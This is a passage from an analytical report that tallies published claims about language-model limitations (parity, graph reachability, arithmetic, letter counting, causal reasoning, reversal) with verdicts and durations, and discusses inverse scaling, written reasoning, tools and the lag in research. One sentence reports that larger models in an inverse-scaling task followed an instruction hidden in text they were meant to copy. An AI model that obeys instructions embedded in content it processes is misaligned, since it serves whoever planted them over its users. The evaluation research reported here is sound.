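| One layer cannot compose functions on long lists (Peng and colleagues) | None | Stands |
| Immediate answers cannot solve large systems of linear equations | TC⁰ ≠ P | Unaffected, still conditional |
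| Immediate answers cannot solve directed reachability on large graphs | L ≠ NL | Unaffected, still conditional |
| Computing attention takes quadratic time (Keles and colleagues) | SETH | Lost its support |

The TC⁰ bound doesn't depend on SETH. Its proof shows how to turn any transformer of the specified kind into a threshold circuit that does the same calculation, without assuming that satisfiability or any other problem is hard. This refutation doesn't affect the results in the two conditional rows, but similar ones could. Researchers had relied on SETH for about 25 years before it was refuted. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes that the refutations underline the importance of bounds that need no hypothesis.

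### Suitable weights and learned weights

A theorem that transformers can compute a function shows that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained a four-layer transformer on parity with 65,536 examples of eight bits each. There are only 256 such strings, so the network could have memorized every answer. Yet in five runs, its accuracy on training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1%, close to chance.

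A theory that Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin published in 2024 helps explain this failure, which does not come from a limit on what the network can represent. Flipping any single bit of the input flips its parity. Hahn and Rofin showed that for tasks this sensitive, the weight settings that work are isolated, so a small change to the weights ruins the solution. Training adjusts the weights in small steps and is unlikely to find these settings.

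Altabaa and colleagues also gave networks a list of one-way links and asked whether a particular link was in it. The networks failed when training supplied only the final answer. They succeeded at almost every size when training also marked each link as a match or not, although this version put the question before the list, which may also have helped. Bai and colleagues had similarly used extra training signals to take a network from failure to near-perfect scores on multiplication. The theorem on written steps likewise proves only that some transformer can use the steps correctly, not that training will produce it.

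### Predictions and results

Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of small networks trained on each task and of five released models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning switched off. To pass a yes-or-no task, a model had to be right about 95% of the time. These are some of the results:

| Task | TC⁰ bound | Small trained networks | Released models, reasoning off |
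|---|---|---|---|
| Are at least half the bits 1? | Not ruled out | Passed at 256 bits | Failed at 128 bits |
| Parity | Not ruled out | Failed | Failed |
| Adding binary numbers | Not ruled out | Passed only on short numbers | Failed |
| Is this link in the list? | Not ruled out | Failed without extra labels | Passed |
| Directed reachability | Probably ruled out for large graphs | Failed even with 8 points | Failed |

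The TC⁰ bound is only a ceiling, so it would be unfair to count every task it doesn't rule out as a predicted success. Counted that way, it would match the released models on only 4 of 17 tasks. It correctly predicted failure on directed and undirected reachability, but the theorem is about very large graphs and can't explain why the small networks already failed on graphs with eight points. Two of the three theories based on hard attention correctly predicted failure on parity, but all three also predicted failure on the first task in the table, which the small networks learned. Since much smaller transformers pass that task, the transformer design can't explain why the released models fail it.

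With reasoning on, GPT-5 passed most of the tasks at the largest size tested, including parity and directed reachability. This fits the theorem on written steps well. But reasoning also helped with tasks that need no extra depth, such as deciding whether at least half the bits are 1, so additional sequential steps can't be the only reason it helps.

Peng and colleagues offered weaker evidence for their suspicion about deeper models. They printed six short puzzles, such as one about where Ken is relative to Xaive, that they had given to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard by January 2024. Seventeen of the 18 answers were wrong. But each puzzle involved only a few people, whereas the theorem applies to a layer of realistic size only when there are thousands. The models could also reason step by step, which the theorem excludes. The large open models tested in *ImplicitHop* also followed such short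 chains reliably with reasoning turned off.

### What a proof adds to a track record

A correct theorem stays true, so we can't measure how long it lasted, but it may not apply to newer models. Reasoning models fall outside the assumptions of most of these theorems, without contradicting any of them. A proof can rule out one way of solving a problem. For example, if L ≠ NL, no amount of training will let a transformer of fixed depth solve directed reachability on graphs of every size when it must answer immediately. But we usually can't use a proof to predict the input size at which a released model will start to fail.

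The verdicts below therefore apply to performance on the tasks and leave the theorems as they are.

| Claim | Conditions | Verdict | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers cannot decide parity on long strings (June 2019) | Immediate answer | Partly dissolved: GPT-5 passes at 128 bits with reasoning; all five models fail without it | At most 74 months, to GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Transformers cannot solve directed reachability on large graphs (October 2023) | Immediate answer | Partly dissolved: GPT-5 passes on graphs of 128 points with reasoning; all five models fail without it | At most 22 months, to GPT-5 in August 2025 |
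| One attention layer cannot compose functions on long lists (February 2024) | A single layer | None: proved, but leading models have many layers | – |

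## The tally of outcomes, times and causes

The table below lists 28 claims. The "Strength" column separates observations about particular models from forecasts about their successors and claims of impossibility. In the months column, "≤ 52" means a released model succeeded within 52 months of the claim, and "43 so far" means the claim was 43 months old in December 2026. For partly dissolved claims, the "≤" figure is the time until a model succeeded using the aid that the claim had excluded.

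| Claim | Claimant and date | Strength | Conditions | Verdict | Months | What removed it or raised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyday reasoning and mathematics** | | | | | | |
| GPT-2 fails simple prompts | Marcus, Jan 2020 | Observation | Short completion | Undecided: GPT-4 got 9 of 9, on public prompts | 83 so far; high score at 38 | Size and fine-tuning, not separated |
| GPT-3 fails simple prompts | Marcus and Davis, Aug 2020 | Observation | Short completion | Undecided: GPT-4 got 6 of 6, on public prompts | 76 so far; high score at 31 | The same |
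| No text model will learn that objects move with a table | LeCun, Jan 2022 | Impossibility | Text only | Undecided: refuted by one right answer, but no success rate | 59 so far; refuted at 14 | Probably ordinary text |
| Larger models will not solve MATH | Hendrycks and colleagues, Mar 2021 | Forecast | No calculator | Undecided: 94.8%, on public problems | 69 so far; high score at 46 | Mathematical text, written solutions, voting |
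| **Arithmetic** | | | | | | |
| "Three plus five" is beyond text-only models | Bender and Koller, July 2020 | Impossibility | Immediate answer | Dissolved | 0 | Size |
| GPT-3 fails most two-digit products | Brown and colleagues, May 2020 | Observation | Immediate answer | Dissolved for later models | ≤ 52 | Training other than size |
| Models fail longer products | Dziri and colleagues, May 2023 | Observation | Immediate answer | Partly dissolved, up to 126 × 126 | 43 so far | Unknown |
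| Models fail nine-digit products | *LLM Mental Math*, May 2025 | Observation | Written reasoning | Undecided: seven public questions | 19 so far | Written reasoning |
| Models fail long sums | Brown and colleagues, May 2020 | Observation | Tools allowed | Dissolved, up to 100 digits | < 72 | Tools |
| **Letters** | | | | | | |
| Models miscount "strawberry" | Chatbot users, mid-2024 | Observation | No tools | Undecided | About 29 so far | Spelling out; training on the question |
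| Models miscount a given letter in other words | Chatbot users, mid-2024 | Observation | No tools | Undecided | About 29 so far | Spelling out |
| Models miscount all the letters of invented words | Chatbot users, mid-2024 | Observation | Immediate answer | Dissolved | ≤ 24 | Size, within one family |
| Models miscount a given letter in invented words | Rabe and colleagues, Nov 2025 | Observation | Immediate answer | Undecided | 13 so far | – |
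| Models lose count of long runs | Dai and Fan, May 2026 | Observation | No tools | Persisting | 7 so far | – |
| **Causal reasoning** | | | | | | |
| Models cannot be causal | Zečević and colleagues, 2023 | Impossibility | Any | None: no score could refute it | – | – |
| Models cannot infer causes from correlations | Jin and colleagues, June 2023 | Observation | No tools | Undecided | 42 so far | Reasoning model, staged prompts |
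| Models fail CLadder | Jin and others, 2023 | Observation | Reasoning off | Persisting | About 36 so far | – |
| The same | The same | Observation | Reasoning on | Undecided | About 36 so far | Written reasoning; perhaps surface patterns |
| Models are at chance on CounterBench | Chen and colleagues, Feb 2025 | Observation | No guided procedure | Persisting | 22 so far | – |
| Models answer open "what if" questions weakly | Wang and colleagues, Aug 2026 | Observation | Free text | None: no success rate | – | – |
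| **Composition** | | | | | | |
| Networks cannot apply SCAN's rules to held-out commands | Lake and Baroni, Nov 2017 | Observation | SCAN data alone | Partly dissolved | ≤ 54 | Earlier training on English; worked examples |
| Accuracy falls towards zero on longer chains | Dziri and colleagues, May 2023 | Forecast | Written reasoning, no tools | Persisting | 43 so far | – |
| Models cannot join two known facts | Press and colleagues, 2022 | Observation | Immediate answer | Persisting | About 48 so far | – |
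| **Reversal** | | | | | | |
| Training on "A is B" does not teach "B is A" | Berglund and colleagues, Sept 2023 | Forecast | Ordinary training | Persisting | 39 so far | – |
| Models cannot recall stored facts in reverse | Berglund and colleagues, Sept 2023 | Observation | Immediate answer | Partly dissolved | ≤ 23 | Written reasoning |
| **Proved limits** | | | | | | |
| Transformers cannot decide parity | Hahn, June 2019 | Impossibility | Immediate answer | Partly dissolved | ≤ 74 | Written reasoning |
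| Transformers cannot solve directed reachability | Merrill and Sabharwal, Oct 2023 | Impossibility | Immediate answer | Partly dissolved | ≤ 22 | Written reasoning |
| One layer cannot compose functions | Peng and colleagues, Feb 2024 | Impossibility | One layer | None: proved, but real models have many layers | – | – |

The tally has no rows for the bets on image generators and on ten tasks by 2027, because they concern other kinds of system or many abilities at once. It also has no row for the forecast by Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, because the published tests of released models aren't relevant to it.

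| Strength | Dissolved | Partly dissolved | Persisting | Undecided | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Forecast | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossibility | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 3 |

"Undecided" is the largest group, but some claims in it are much more uncertain than others. A leading model of 2026 would almost certainly not lose count of three trophies, and that row is undecided only because nobody has run a few hundred new prompts of the kind. It is much less clear whether models can infer causes from correlations.

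The two testable impossibility claims that rested on argument, by Bender and Koller and by LeCun, were both wrong. The proved limits on parity and reachability still hold under their assumptions, one of which is an unproven conjecture, and models avoid these limits by writing out steps. Two cases of each kind are too few to establish a rule. Deciding which claims belong in the forecast row is also partly a matter of judgement. The claims about long chains and reversal went beyond the tested models but didn't rule out success forever, so a reader could class both as observations, leaving MATH as the only forecast.

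### How long the limitations lasted

The four dissolved claims lasted at most 0, 24, 52 and 72 months, an average of 37. This average leaves out claims that still persist, so it can't show how long a limitation of language models usually lasts. A claim made in May 2023, for example, is included only if it dissolved within 43 months; otherwise it is counted as persisting.

The six persisting claims are 7, 22, 36, 39, 43 and about 48 months old, a total of 195 months. A standard correction divides the months observed for both ended and persisting claims by the number of endings. This gives (148 + 195) / 4, or about 86 months, more than twice the simple average. The partly dissolved claims also remain open under their original conditions, and including their 319 months raises the estimate to about 166 months.

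These figures show little more than the direction of the error. The method assumes that a limitation is equally likely to end in any month, and with only four endings, one more would change the result a lot. The intervals are also upper bounds, and some undecided claims have probably ended. If we count the four undecided claims with dated high scores (at 14, 31, 38 and 46 months) as dissolved, the simple average is 35 months and the corrected average, without the partly dissolved claims, is 59.

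### A larger network and more data

Two of the claimed limitations, on simple addition and on counting the letters in random strings, clearly disappeared because models got larger. But greater size did not improve reversal, and a much smaller model later outperformed GPT-3 at multiplying two-digit numbers.

The Inverse Scaling Prize tested the effect of size more directly, by offering prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that the contest drew 99 entries. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000 each, and none qualified for a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize. The organisers ran the entries on several series of models, including some that entrants could not test for themselves. The largest models were trained with roughly 100,000 times as much computation as the smallest. People found the winning tasks easy and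 agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

In one winning task, Memo Trap, the model must write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to finish with "fonder", because they had memorized the proverb better. In another, the model must choose whether a dog or a pigeon is what a beagle is *not* a type of. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the smallest models choose at random, while bigger ones have learned that beagles are dogs but miss the "not", and so choose "dog" with high confidence. If so, accuracy should rise again in still larger models that handle the "not", and a graph of accuracy against size would be U-shaped.

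Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, checked this before the full report on the contest came out. They ran all eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Accuracy still fell with size on four tasks, turned back up on six and rose throughout on one. Later models did better on several tasks:

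| Task | Largest PaLM (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) | Reasoning models (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a valid "if… then" argument | Recovering, but below the smallest PaLM | Near-perfect | Above 98% |
| Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Strong recovery | 100% | Mostly near-perfect |
| Choose the fact that would answer a question | Still falling | Good | No change with longer reasoning |
| Finish a famous phrase in a new way (Memo Trap) | Below chance | Below chance, and below every GPT-3 model | o3 and o4-mini improve with longer reasoning; Claude Sonnet 4 does worse with reasoning on |

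The last column comes from Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, who reran nine of the eleven tasks.

The recovery was often partial. Wei and colleagues warn that a U-shaped curve doesn't mean a task is solved, and PaLM's best score on the negated questions was close to chance. McKenzie and colleagues add that on three of the six "U-shaped" tasks, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. The same team had no details of GPT-4's size or training, so its gains can't be credited to size alone.

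The first task in the table is also flawed because the right answer is always "yes", so a small model that tends to answer "yes" scores 100% without any logic. Part of the apparent decline in scores with size came from larger models losing that tendency. Even the 98% in 2025 would be more convincing if half the arguments had been invalid.

The contest shows that extrapolating from model size can mislead whether accuracy is rising or falling. Hendrycks and colleagues extended a slow rise and projected that an absurdly large model would be needed. Someone who had extended the falling curves of 2022 would have expected GPT-4 to fail at judging bets, but it judged them all correctly. Another task required models to copy text while ignoring an instruction hidden in it. Accuracy first rose with size, then fell as larger models became better at following instructions, including those they were supposed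 to ignore.

Smaller models still sometimes beat larger ones. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists 13 kinds of question, including jigsaw puzzles, on which larger models that read images did worse than smaller ones in at least three of four model families. For text, Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, compared 31 models on 1,485 standard problems and found that small models beat large ones on 7.7% of them. On those problems, the large models trailed by 44 percentage points. Some of that gap must be luck, because Hakim chose the problems on which small models had won. But when Hakim asked for brief answers, the large models gained 26 points and the gap shrank to 15. Many of the large models could evidently solve the problems but went wrong when they answered at length.

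### Written reasoning

Written reasoning accounts for three of the five partly dissolved claims: reversed recall of stored facts, parity and reachability. It also contributed to the success on SCAN. The definition of "partly dissolved" inflates this count, because the aid it excludes is usually reasoning. The comparisons still isolate the effect of reasoning. For example, GPT-5 failed parity with reasoning off and passed with it on, using a network of the same size.

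The prize tasks allow a similar comparison from before the first reasoning models. Adding one solved example to the prompt stopped accuracy from falling with size on the four tasks where larger PaLM models had still been doing worse. When Wei and colleagues added written reasoning to the example, accuracy rose steadily with size on four tasks, including the negated questions, though it still dipped slightly for the largest model on Memo Trap. Models with only a billion weights often gained nothing from writing out steps, so size and written reasoning are not really competing explanations.

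More reasoning can make a model less accurate. Gema and colleagues told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it wrote more. The researchers also sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With five distracting sentences in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. Irrelevant remarks about philosophy did almost no harm. The models seem to have been distracted by material that looked like part of a calculation.

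### Reinforcement learning

The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to isolate because it usually comes with longer reasoning. For example, comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 on long tasks doesn't separate the two causes, because only R1 could write out its reasoning.

The better evidence is that training models to reason stopped their earlier errors from causing further ones, which making them larger had not done. Reinforcement learning helped much less with reversal, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed low. No row in the table is marked "dissolved" because of reinforcement learning alone.

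### Tools

Only the row on long sums depends on tools, mainly because most critics were asking what a network can do by itself, so most tests excluded calculators and code. For a person who just wants a correct total, a program removes nearly all of the limitation, whether or not the network has improved.

### Training on the famous question

A developer can also remove a famous failure by training on it, deliberately or not, without fixing the underlying weakness. This makes the "strawberry" row hard to date. Dataconomy (2025) reported in December that GPT-5.2 still counted two r's, four months after GPT-5's perfect scores and four months before OpenAI announced success.

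The same announcement said that ChatGPT could now handle the question about walking or driving to a car wash. 9to5Google found that ChatGPT answered both questions correctly, but GPT-5.5 still told TechRadar's reporter to walk, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini and Grok both pointed out that the car has to be there. Grok added that the question had become a popular test of whether an AI grasps the actual goal. This shows that the question was in Grok's training data or in search results it retrieved, so its correct answer is little evidence of how well it handles errands in general.

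### Which failures get into the record

Four of the 28 rows come from one viral question about "strawberry". Famous failures attract retests and training data that obscure ones don't. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated search for failures across generations of OpenAI and Mistral models. Some kinds of failure disappeared in newer models and others persisted. The newer failures tended to be in narrow scientific fields. One cluster for GPT-5.2 concerned a detail of electron spin spectroscopy, a failure unlikely to become widely known.

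Researchers seldom retest a failure after a new model is released. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies from the year to July 2026. The newest model in each was typically 281 days old when the study appeared, and only three studies had clearly rerun their tests on a successor. Iacono picked the studies by hand for variety, so the numbers don't describe the whole field.

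*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a far larger sample of 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. It compared the models tested with the best ones available at the time, using an index of general ability. The typical gap was about a third larger than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing. But most papers did not give the date of their tests, and among those that did, the typical gap was only a third as large. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. The study reran none of the experiments, so it can't show how many of the conclusions would change.

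Bowman named this habit "underclaiming" in 2021. When he repeated his count of papers for a conference later that year, the typical lag was two years instead of nearly three. He worried that a company seeing a system work well would have little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and might then ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased. He also worried that underclaiming would leave people less prepared for what better systems will do.

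Some papers from 2026 still base general claims about language models on older models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* called letter counting "a systematic weakness" in April 2026, based on evidence from small models from 2024. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, describe many failures as intrinsic to the design of language models, but the "newer" models in their discussion of reasoning about other people's beliefs are GPT-4o and o1-mini, also from 2024. Some of the tally's six "persisting" verdicts may also be out of date, because none of the scores behind them comes from GPT-6 Astra.

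Tests of old models make limitations look more durable than they are, while attention to famous failures probably makes them look less durable, because developers fix what people complain about. Nobody has measured either bias well enough to correct for it.

The table is also a tiny sample. For *LLLMs* (2025), Kostikova, Wang and colleagues searched almost 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025 and found 14,648 that discuss the limitations of language models in some depth. By early 2025, such papers made up more than 30% of papers on language models. They used a language model to sort the papers by their abstracts. Its ratings matched human raters' ratings about as well as those matched each other, though it tended to overstate how much a paper discussed limitations.

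Reasoning was the largest topic at the main language-technology conferences, where it made up 36.4% of the limitation papers, compared with 10.9% on the preprint server. Together, these shares come to roughly 2,200 papers, some counted twice. The 25 claims with verdicts here equal about 1% of that number and include nothing on social bias or security, the two largest topics among the preprints. The tally therefore can't show, for example, that a sixth of all limitations have dissolved.

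### Moving the 90% mark

Some verdicts depend on where the mark stands:

| Mark | Changes from the verdicts at 90% |
|---|---|
| 50% | As at 70%; joining two facts also becomes dissolved |
| 70% | As at 80%; reversed recall of stored facts also becomes dissolved, at 74% |
| 80% | CLadder with reasoning off and CounterBench go from persisting to undecided, because simple programs score about as well |
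| 95% | Reversed recall and CLadder with reasoning on become persisting, at about 93% and 94.7% |
| 99% | As at 95%; long sums with tools, parity and reachability also become undecided, because the published results are not precise enough |

MATH would also miss a 95% threshold, with a score of 94.8%, but that score dates from the start of 2025 and later models have very probably beaten it. Two-digit multiplication would still count as dissolved with a 99% threshold, but the time would grow from 52 to 67 months. Qwen2.5 reached only 98.6%, and the first model known to do better is GPT-5.2.

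Three persisting claims hardly depend on where the pass mark is set. Two concern long chains and long runs of identical items, which can be any length, so a lower mark only increases the length at which models fail. The third concerns reversal by inference, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored so low after ordinary fine-tuning that it would fail under any sensible mark.

The tally depends more on the conditions each claim allows than on the threshold for counting it as dissolved. Moving the threshold between 80% and 95% adds no claims to the dissolved group and removes none, though better-documented tests might move some. If written reasoning were allowed for every claim, the group would gain reversed recall, parity and reachability, at the sizes tested. It would also gain SCAN if that claim allowed earlier training on English and worked examples, bringing the total from four claims to eight. If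 tools were banned, the claim about long sums would most likely count as persisting.
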